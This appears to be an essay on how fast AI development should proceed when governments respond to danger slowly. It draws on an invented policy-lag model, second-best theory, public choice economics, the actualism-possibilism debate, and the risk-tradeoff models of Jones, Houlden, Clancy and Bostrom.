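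Assuming optimal government also separates the danger of a technology from the danger of bad policy. In the invented lag model, the hazard rate rises with technology until the government's policy takes effect and removes the hazard. At the original speed, the chance of catastrophe is 36.2 percent with a 20-year lag and 4.9 percent with no lag, so slow policy accounts for about 31 percentage points. Doubling the speed lowers the no-lag chance to 2.5 percent but raises the chance with a lag to 46.5 percent, so slow policy then accounts for 44 points. Someone who saw only the rise from 36.2 to 46.5 percent might conclude that fast technology is dangerous in itself.

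If governments took 5 years instead of 20 to put a warranted policy into effect, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 36.2 to 10.6 percent. Halting all progress during the 20-year lag would lower it only to 22.1 percent. An adviser who took the lag for granted might never mention shortening it, even though that is the more valuable reform.

Advice that assumes optimal policy can mislead when governments fall short of it. Even if faster AI development is safe under optimal policy, it may not be helpful before policy improves.

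### The theory of the second best

Economists ran into the same problem with free trade and competition. In an ideal economy, every market satisfies certain conditions for efficiency. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one market can't satisfy them, making all the others do so can leave people worse off. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) explains that their proof concerns optimization in general, so it also applies outside economics.

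Suppose we want to maximize some goal F, which depends on quantities x₁ to xₙ, subject to a limit on resources, G = 0. Let Fᵢ be what a little more of xᵢ adds to the goal and Gᵢ what it uses up. At the best point, for every i,

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

In words, the rate at which we are willing to trade one quantity for another equals the rate at which we can. Now suppose that something prevents this for x₁, so that F₁/Fₙ is stuck at k times G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1. Write this new constraint as H = 0, and let Hᵢ be the effect on H of a little more of xᵢ. The best choice still available then satisfies

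Fᵢ / Fₙ = (λGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (λGₙ + μHₙ)

where λ and μ measure how costly the resource limit and the new constraint are. The old rule usually stops being right even for the quantities that nothing prevents us from setting as before. It survives only in special cases, when the quantities are separable, which roughly means that changing one doesn't affect the trade-offs among the others.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives an example about tariffs. A small country produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. With no other distortions, it would be best to have no tariffs. But suppose the country is stuck with a tariff on Z, so people buy too little Z and too much X. The best tariff on Y then depends on how people use the goods:

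- If people use Y together with X, the tariff on Y should be higher than the one on Z, because it discourages them from buying so much X.
- If Y can replace either of the others, its tariff should lie between zero and the tariff on Z.
- If people use Y together with Z, the country should subsidize Y, which draws buyers back to Z.

The speed of AI development resembles the tariff on Y. In the lag model with no lag, faster is always safer. If nobody can shorten a 20-year lag, the safest speed is half the original one. The advice changes because speed and policy interact, so that each year of lag does more harm when technology is moving faster. If speed and lag each added their own separate amount of risk, a slow government would still be bad news, but it would not change the best speed. (The lag model is an analogy to the theorem rather than an instance of it, since it has no budget to divide.)

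Some policy failures make the world more dangerous without changing whether faster or slower AI development is the better advice. Military use that raises the danger equally at every level of technology is one example. An adviser therefore needs to know the specific way a government fails.

Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem concerns the ratios at which we trade things off and settles little about whether we should generally try to get close to an ideal. If we describe outcomes by what we value for its own sake, and more of each such thing is always better, he thinks the best achievable outcome may well be the one closest to the ideal. That seems right for AI. Survival and prosperity are still worth having under a bad government, but speed is only a means to them, and the best means under a bad government can be completely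 different from the best means under an ideal one.

*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the Cato Journal, criticizes the theory more harshly, arguing that it suits blackboard demonstrations and cannot advance the analysis of public issues. Nobody can derive the right speed for AI from Lipsey and Lancaster's proof, but the proof does rule out the common inference that a policy would help because it would help if everything else were optimal.

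The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offers a subtler defence of ideal rules. Suppose we don't know whether a distortion elsewhere makes the best tariff higher or lower than the ideal one. If damage grows faster and faster as policy strays from its best setting, a departure in the wrong direction does more harm than one in the right direction does good, so we should stick to the ideal rule. Lipsey replies that damage need not grow this way, and that in his tariff example it eventually grows more slowly. Lipsey (2012) returns to the dispute in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of a policy change depends on its context.

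Ng's argument has a more basic problem when applied to AI. It works only if we have no idea whether government failure raises or lowers the best speed of development. When the failure is slowness, we have reason to think it lowers the best speed, because a longer lag always does so in the lag model.

### Realism about the remedy

The case for slowing AI often begins with the failings of governments and ends by giving them a difficult job:

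1. Governments respond late or weakly to the danger from AI.
2. Under such governments, faster AI raises the chance of an existential catastrophe.
3. Slower AI would therefore lower it.
4. Governments should therefore slow AI.

The claim about faster AI holds only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough. Even if its other premises are true, the case for a slowdown also assumes that a government that handles AI risk badly would handle a slowdown well. The argument's opening claim, that governments handle AI risk badly, is evidence against that assumption.

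In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for the mistake of framing a choice as one between an ideal and an imperfect existing institution. *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the passage. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. For AI, that means comparing the present race, with its weak rules, to the slowdown that a real legislature would pass and a real agency would enforce.

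The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists three fallacies that Demsetz thought the nirvana approach invited. The first is that the grass is always greener elsewhere, as when someone sees that the AI race is dangerous and assumes that government control must be safer. The second is the free lunch, as when a supporter of a pause counts the extra safety research but overlooks the danger from existing models in the meantime, or the ground lost to a rival country. The third is that people could be different, as when someone assumes that officials who neglected pandemics would become patient and impartial once they regulated AI.

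Supporters of speed can make the same mistakes. A company that cites the planner models against a pause is comparing the clumsy pause governments would really run with a safety policy no government has adopted. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's own article on property rights was a perfect example of the approach he condemned two years later.

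Public choice theory, which the economist James Buchanan helped to found, is one way to predict what a real government would do. Public choice theorists assume that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own aims in politics much as they do in markets, and work out how they would behave under particular rules. In his Nobel lecture in 1986, Buchanan urged economists to stop giving advice as if a benevolent despot had hired them. Shulman uses the same method to explain why politicians neglect catastrophes.

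If we assume realistic governments, we have to ask who would gain from a limit on AI development. Established companies might welcome a limit that kept newcomers out. Armed forces would probably seek an exemption, and any official who could grant one would attract lobbyists. Some of these people would also have reasons to keep the limit after it had stopped being useful. An adviser who expects these problems would favour a limit with few exemptions and an expiry date.

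Public choice theory is not an argument for doing nothing, because the incentives it describes also operate when governments subsidize data centres or fund military AI. A government that stays out of safety policy may still be speeding up AI development.

### Whether a crude limit needs less skill

Supporters of a slowdown can reasonably reply that a government can be bad at one task and adequate at another. For example, checking that nobody is training models is easier than measuring each company's existential risk, which a risk ceiling would require. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after the release of Fable 5, whereas Congress had not passed a frontier safety law by early December.

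In the lag model, if the full safety policy still takes effect 20 years after action is warranted but a halt in progress takes only five years to arrange, the chance of catastrophe falls from 36.2 to 28.6 percent. If the halt takes ten years to arrange, the chance falls only to 33 percent.

The halt can also backfire by delaying the full policy. It might take the pressure off legislators, or occupy the officials who would otherwise have written that policy. The frozen technology remains dangerous, so each year of delay adds to the total risk. If a halt that began after five years delayed the full policy by more than seven and a half years, the total risk would be higher than without a halt.

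Crude limits also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built R1, which competed with the best models of the time. The final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold.

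A government needs little skill to impose a crude limit, but rather more to keep it useful. The reply therefore works best for a short limit that gives time to develop something better, and less well for one that has to last for decades.

### What a government could do and what it will do

Suppose an adviser knows that a government could follow faster AI development with strict safety policy, but expects that it won't. Moral philosophers have a smaller version of this problem, about an academic who procrastinates. Holly Smith described the original case in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses a well-known variant.

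*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no offer. She is able to write them but would not do so if she agreed.

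Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists think she ought to decline, because declining would in fact lead to a better outcome than agreeing.

For an AI version, imagine a legislature deciding whether to pass a subsidy that would double the speed of AI progress. It could also set up a regulator able to respond to danger within 5 years. But whether or not it passes the subsidy, it will put off setting up the regulator, and the response will take 20 years. The lag model gives the chance of catastrophe in each case.

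| | Response within 5 years (possible) | Response after 20 years (what will happen) |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 9.5% | 46.5% |
| No subsidy | 10.6% | 36.2% |

The best course is to pay the subsidy and set up the regulator. A possibilist therefore concludes that the legislature ought to pay the subsidy, although this will lead to the worst of the four outcomes. An actualist concludes that it ought not to.

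A common objection to possibilism is that it can require an act that leads to the worst possible outcome. Possibilists answer that people can also have conditional obligations. On their view, the legislature ought to subsidize and regulate, but given that it won't regulate, it ought not to subsidize.

Actualism has its own problems. It seems to excuse people too easily, since the legislature's own laziness becomes its reason for doing less. It also seems to produce conflicting duties, because the legislature ought not to subsidize, yet it ought to subsidize and regulate, since doing both would turn out best. Jackson and Pargetter's answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that if Procrastinate did agree and write, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write, so her reason for declining would disappear. By the same reasoning, a legislature that did both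 things would have done everything it ought.

The two sides disagree less about policy advice than about principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibilists can accept that a friend should tell Procrastinate to decline, even though they think she has a duty to agree. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. So neither view gives an adviser a reason to recommend the subsidy if they expect the regulator to arrive too late.

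However, advice can change what a government will do. The expected 20-year delay is a prediction about people who listen to experts and worry about elections. If an adviser's public support for a regulator would lead the legislature to set one up, a realistic forecast has to include that effect, and an adviser who treats the delay as fixed may help cause the delay.

Unlike Procrastinate, the legislature can also combine two decisions into one. It could pass a law that releases the subsidy only after the regulator is ready, so the outcome would depend much less on the goodwill of later politicians. They could still repeal the condition, but they would have to do so openly.

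### Who is receiving the advice

The dispute about Procrastinate concerns what one agent could do later, whereas a company deciding how fast to develop AI depends on other people to pass the law it hopes for. Even a possibilist counts only the acts that the agent can perform, so a company can't treat a future safety law as part of its own best plan. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter as saying that the right set of options depends on exactly which question we want to answer. A legislator and the head of a laboratory are answering different questions when they consider how fast AI should develop.

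The table applies this to the lag model at its original speed, with a 20-year lag unless somebody shortens it.

| Audience | What it can change | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | How soon policy takes effect | Shorten the lag to 5 years, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 36.2% to 10.6%; faster development could then lower it further |
| AI companies acting together | How fast technology advances | Slow down once action is warranted; halving the speed from then on lowers the chance to 29.5% |
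| Funder | Which work gets money | Compare the cost of a shorter lag with the cost of slower progress |
| Researcher | What to study and publish | Prefer safety work to work that mainly speeds up AI |

An adviser could tell the legislature to reform itself and then welcome faster AI, and tell companies to slow down until the reform happens. These recommendations are consistent because both follow from the same policy lag, which the legislature can shorten but companies mostly can't.

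A funder can compare the two kinds of work directly. In this example, cutting the lag by one year lowers cumulative risk about as much as slowing the whole industry by 15 percent for the 20 years after action becomes warranted. The exact figure depends on invented numbers, but a modest administrative reform could plausibly reduce risk as much as a large and unpopular slowdown.

The audiences sometimes overlap, because large companies lobby governments. A company that helps defeat a safety law and then cites slow government as something it cannot change has helped cause that slowness. A company that slows down alone also achieves less than the table suggests.

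### Building capacity before choosing a speed

If shortening the lag is valuable, governments could work on that now and decide on speed later. Winter and Bullock propose roughly this under the name "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well.

Winter and Bullock assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity to provide it takes years. Their argument depends most on this last assumption, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing within weeks could safely wait until the danger was obvious. They add that institutions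 tend to notice exponential growth too late. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year.

Most of their measures would cost companies little. These include government testing of models, protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft, and a reserve corps of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

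Shortening the lag suits an adviser who is unsure how governments will behave, because in the lag model a shorter lag lowers risk at every speed. Winter and Bullock also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. Such a rule ties protection to the technology instead of the date, and in the planner models this link is why faster progress can reduce risk. It also puts the later response into law now, so less depends on whether future legislators procrastinate.

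Realistic governments may also struggle to build this capacity. The US government let its AI testing centre decline, and Winter and Bullock concede that both the United States and the EU struggle to hire experts. Still, hiring good evaluators is a less demanding task for a government than choosing the right speed for AI.

A capable government could also misuse its capacity. Winter and Bullock therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They prefer abilities that protect citizens without making it much easier to threaten them, such as testing models. But emergency powers let a government act within days, so without them the plan shortens the time it takes to understand a danger more than the time it takes to stop one. Testing also carries some risk, because the agency would learn which models are best at hacking, and the armed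 forces will want those models.

In April 2026, they also argued that their measures were politically realistic, whereas a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That November, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Restrictions fall short of a moratorium, but forecasts of what is politically possible can go out of date within months.

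The harder problem is that postponing a decision about speed lets AI advance as fast as the companies choose while governments hire and train people. Winter and Bullock are comfortable with this, partly because new technologies have usually been beneficial and partly because research would continue in authoritarian states. They also suggest that a richer society will be more willing and able to prevent catastrophes. The planner models make the same argument, but it is weakest here because it needs a government that can turn wealth into safety, and Winter and Bullock's essay is about how to build such a government.

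Building capacity without slowing down sacrifices little safety if action is not yet warranted, but if it already is, the two measures work better together. Suppose that building capacity cuts the lag in the model from 20 years to 10. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 36.2 to 18.1 percent, and halting progress during those ten years lowers it further, to 13.9 percent.

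## Expected value when the kind of government is uncertain

An adviser rarely knows whether effective AI policy will take 5 years or 20, or how much of the danger comes from having AI rather than developing it. Even an adviser who knew both might not recommend the speed with the lowest risk, because faster progress also brings wealth and medical treatments sooner, and some people would accept a little more risk for that.

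Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that speeding up helps both to gain the benefits of growth and to avoid a catastrophe, until growth reaches the rate that minimizes cumulative risk. Beyond that rate, someone who values the benefits of growth will want to go faster than someone who only wants to avoid a catastrophe.

### The value of a speed-up

Let B be the expected benefits of a speed-up, and let K be what a catastrophe would cost, in the same units. Suppose that each possible combination of government and source of risk, i, has probability pᵢ, and that the speed-up would then change the chance of catastrophe by ΔPᵢ. The expected value of the speed-up is

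V = B - K · Σ pᵢ · ΔPᵢ

The speed-up is worthwhile if the average change in the chance of catastrophe is smaller than B/K. For someone who cares only about lowering risk, B is zero.

The lag model gives an illustration, with invented numbers. Doubling the speed of progress lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.1 percentage points if policy takes 5 years to arrive, and raises it by 10.2 points if policy takes 20 years. If p is the probability of the short lag, the average change in percentage points is

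-1.1 · p + 10.2 · (1 - p)

The speed-up lowers expected existential risk only if p, the probability of a fast government, is above about 90 percent. An adviser who puts p at 80 percent should still expect the speed-up to raise the risk.

Benefits lower this threshold. The table treats them as equal under both governments, for simplicity.

| Benefits as a share of what a catastrophe would cost (B/K) | Probability of the short lag above which doubling the speed is worthwhile |
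|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10.3% or more | Any probability |

For example, suppose that doubling the speed is worth two extra years of life to each person, at today's standard of living. If a catastrophe would cost each person 40 years, B/K is 5 percent, and the adviser needs only 46 percent confidence in the short lag. If we also count future generations and value what they would lose at 1,000 years, B/K falls to 0.2 percent and the threshold rises to 88 percent.

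*AI acceleration*, an essay in the pro-technology newsletter *Faster, Please!*, does not account for uncertainty about the kind of government. It uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to warn that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", and quotes its author's earlier claim that rich nations can solve new problems as they arise, "assuming adequate governance". In the lag model, someone who wants to lower risk would need to be 90 percent sure that governance will be adequate before favoring acceleration.

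Because the possible harm from doubling the speed is about nine times the possible gain, it helps to learn how quickly a government responds before choosing a speed. If a short lag and a long lag are equally likely, doubling the speed without knowing which one applies raises the average chance of catastrophe by 4.6 percentage points. Doubling it only if the lag turns out to be short lowers the average by about 0.6 points.

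So far, this example has included only state risk. Suppose the hazard rate at each level of technology is also proportional to the speed of progress (ζ = 1). Doubling the speed then raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points with a 5-year lag and by 35.1 with a 20-year lag.

Even someone who is 95 percent sure that government has the short lag should expect doubling the speed of AI development to raise existential risk if they see more than about a 6 percent chance that AI's danger is this kind of transition risk.

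### How much risk wealth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. An earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), contains two models, both of which include future generations as well as people now alive.

In the simpler model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones calls the model's risk values "completely made up". The best policy is to use AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10 percent growth divided by 1 percent risk is 10. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6.

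If utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), consumption must grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That would take 40 years of AI use and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 3, the risk worth accepting is 2 percent.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, AI is worth using only until the ratio reaches 5. It is already 6, so the average American should not use AI at all. People with less money may disagree, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Under Jones's equations with γ = 2, anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year would still want to use it.

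In the richer model, society makes one permanent choice about whether to adopt AI. If it adopts AI, it faces the whole existential risk immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
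| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Higher curvature matters so much because it limits how much extra consumption can improve a life. With γ at 2, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6 on Jones's scale, and a year of infinite consumption has a utility of only 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that increase anyway.

These cutoffs are values of B/K for having AI rather than never having it. Speeding up AI only brings its benefits forward, so B/K for a speed-up should be lower. Even if doubling the speed in the lag model secured the entire benefit of 10 percent growth, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of the short lag were above 47 percent with γ at 2, or 73 percent with γ at 3.

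This puts two arguments for speed in tension. The planner's precautions lead to lasting safety only if γ is above 1, but the further γ rises above 1, the less risk is worth taking to become richer. At 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, Jones's formula puts the highest risk worth taking at about 10 percent for AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year.

Longer lives are a much stronger reason to accept risk than higher consumption is. In the model, cutting the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones writes that this benefit is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both concern whether people live or die. Its value therefore doesn't shrink as people grow richer, unlike the value of consumption.

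Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI provides infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure assumes that lower mortality permanently speeds up population growth. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

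Even these high cutoffs are weak reasons to hurry for the sake of future generations, who would still live twice as long if AI arrived 20 years later. Only people who die during the delay would miss out on longer lives.

### Pausing to make AI safer

Jones's models leave out the option of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) adds this option in *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post about Jones's paper. Houlden also lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year when nobody is using AI. His planner discounts future welfare and assumes a constant population.

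Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI because it lets people become richer without AI and gives them a more valuable future to lose. In the case closest to Jones's 40-year example, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, it becomes best never to use AI.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause before people use an AI that provides 30 percent growth at a yearly risk of 1 percent. He assumes the pause reduces that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Depending on the assumptions, total welfare falls by about 0.4 percent or rises by as much as 3.27 percent.

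In his results, the pause helps only if γ is relatively low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. When curvature (γ) is high, people gain less from extra wealth and would use AI only briefly, so they benefit little from making each year of use slightly safer.

Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause. If the yearly risk falls by about 10 percent for each year of waiting, a 5-year pause reduces it from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause to 0.27 percent. In his original results, the best choice in many cases was not to pause at all. In August 2025, he reported that an error had made the code settle on solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases, so the original results probably understate the case for it.

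### What the long-run future is worth

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) compares the benefits of faster science with the danger of engineered pandemics. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Most of his report is about whether this spending is still a good investment if science also lets more people create deadly viruses.

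If these pandemics could not end civilization, the benefits of science would fairly clearly outweigh the harm. In Clancy's model, they do so as long as new biological dangers raise the annual death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly 12 million extra deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. The forecasts he considers most reliable are substantially lower.

Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were experts in the relevant subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. The typical expert saw about a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, while the typical superforecaster saw a 4 percent chance.

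Their disagreement is much larger for extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of his model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current social welfare. By simple proportion, the superforecasters' figures would raise that threshold to roughly 14,000 years.

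Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' estimates. But someone who expects humanity to survive for millions of years, and gives those years full weight, could oppose faster science based on either group's estimates. These results concern biology, but AI raises the same problem, because a tiny change in the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure, can outweigh large and well-measured benefits.

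Clancy also reviews evidence that rich countries have been shifting toward safety. Health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, and the cost of complying with major US health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. This is some reason to expect governments to respond to new dangers. However, healthcare mainly protects the people who buy it, so the trend may be weak evidence of how governments will handle AI.

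### When superintelligence should arrive for people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches much more permissive conclusions by counting only people already alive. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Refusing is dangerous too, because everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough.

In his simplest example, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

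1 - 40/1400 = 97.1%

If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the danger. The table shows some of his results.

| Yearly reduction in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
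|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit of safer AI outweighs the harm from deaths in the meantime, when about 2.5 percent of people die each year. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's equations is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

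The same equations give a much longer wait for someone who wants only to maximize humanity's chance of lasting survival. Suppose that other existential risks total 0.1 percent a year and that superintelligence ends them if it goes well. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this person would wait about 29 years, until the AI risk was below 1 percent, whereas Bostrom's answer for people now alive is 8 months.

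Bostrom also tests what happens if people value each extra year of life less than the one before. Assuming 20 percent risk, 10 percent yearly progress, a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after superintelligence, this changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years. Diminishing value matters much more in Jones's models because it applies to consumption, while the main benefit in Bostrom's model is longer life.

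People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than healthy young people, who can wait for a safer launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier launch.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, safety research removes 5 percent of the risk per year for the five years before this point, then briefly removes risk at a rate of 70 percent per year. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best plan would be to skip those five years if possible, then pause for 1.3 years before launching.

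The plan depends on someone being willing to hold back a nearly finished system. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to pause, but he estimates any current lead is only a few months. Reaching that stage faster without a way to pause there would bring the danger forward and lose the best opportunity to reduce it.

He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early might persuade people that pausing is pointless just before a pause would be useful. A temporary ban might become permanent, or push development into secret or military projects. He therefore does not present his timing results as policy recommendations.

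The expected value of a slowdown should account for these possibilities, just as the expected value of a speed-up should account for slow governments. In the lag model with a 20-year lag, halving the speed once action is warranted lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points. If a bungled slowdown instead leaves the speed unchanged and delays effective policy by another five years, the chance rises by 9.6 points. Under these assumptions, attempting the slowdown lowers expected risk only if it has at least a 59 percent chance of working.

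### What changes the recommendation

We can add the benefits Bostrom describes to the lag model to compare the effects of government, the source of risk and whose welfare counts. Suppose that treatments giving people very long lives arrive at the same time as effective policy, so doubling the speed brings both forward by five years. If people have 40 years left to live on average, their ordinary mortality risk is 1/40 = 0.025 per year, and they avoid a risk of 5 × 0.025 = 0.125 when the treatments arrive five years sooner. The speed-up is therefore worthwhile for people now alive unless it adds more than 0.125 to X.

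In the table, full weight on future generations makes five extra years of these benefits negligible compared with the loss of the whole future. The transition-risk rows use ζ = 1.

| Source of risk | Response lag | Change in chance of catastrophe from doubling speed | Double the speed, with full weight on future generations? | Double the speed, counting only people now alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
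| State risk | 5 years | -1.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| State risk | 20 years | +10.2 points | No | No |
| Transition risk | 5 years | +7.5 points | No | Yes |
| Transition risk | 20 years | +35.1 points | No | No |

How long the government takes to respond affects the recommendation most. Changing only this lag reverses the recommendation in three of the four comparisons. Changing only the source of risk reverses it in one of four, as does changing only whose welfare counts. This ranking depends on the large gap between lags of 5 and 20 years. If the slower government took 8 years instead of 20, doubling the speed of AI development under state risk would raise the chance of catastrophe by only 0.6 points, and the source of risk would matter more.

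The answers also don't show how much the best speed varies with the government's lag. With state risk and a 20-year lag, risk is lowest at half the original speed, while the best speed for people now alive is about 1.2 times the original. With a 5-year lag, these speeds are 2 and 4.9 times the original. So even people now alive who care only about themselves should want much slower progress under the slow government than under the fast one.

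With state risk and a 20-year lag, doubling the speed of AI development is still worthwhile for anyone who expects to live less than about 29 more years. A government that responds slowly to danger could therefore face pressure from older voters to speed up AI, even though this would make the world less safe for their grandchildren.

The weight someone gives future generations matters most when the lag is uncertain. Under state risk, someone who gives them full weight should double the speed only if the short, 5-year lag is at least 90 percent likely. For someone who counts only people now alive, the threshold is about 14 percent. Under transition risk, that second threshold rises to 86 percent, and someone who gives future generations full weight should not double the speed even if the 5-year lag is certain.
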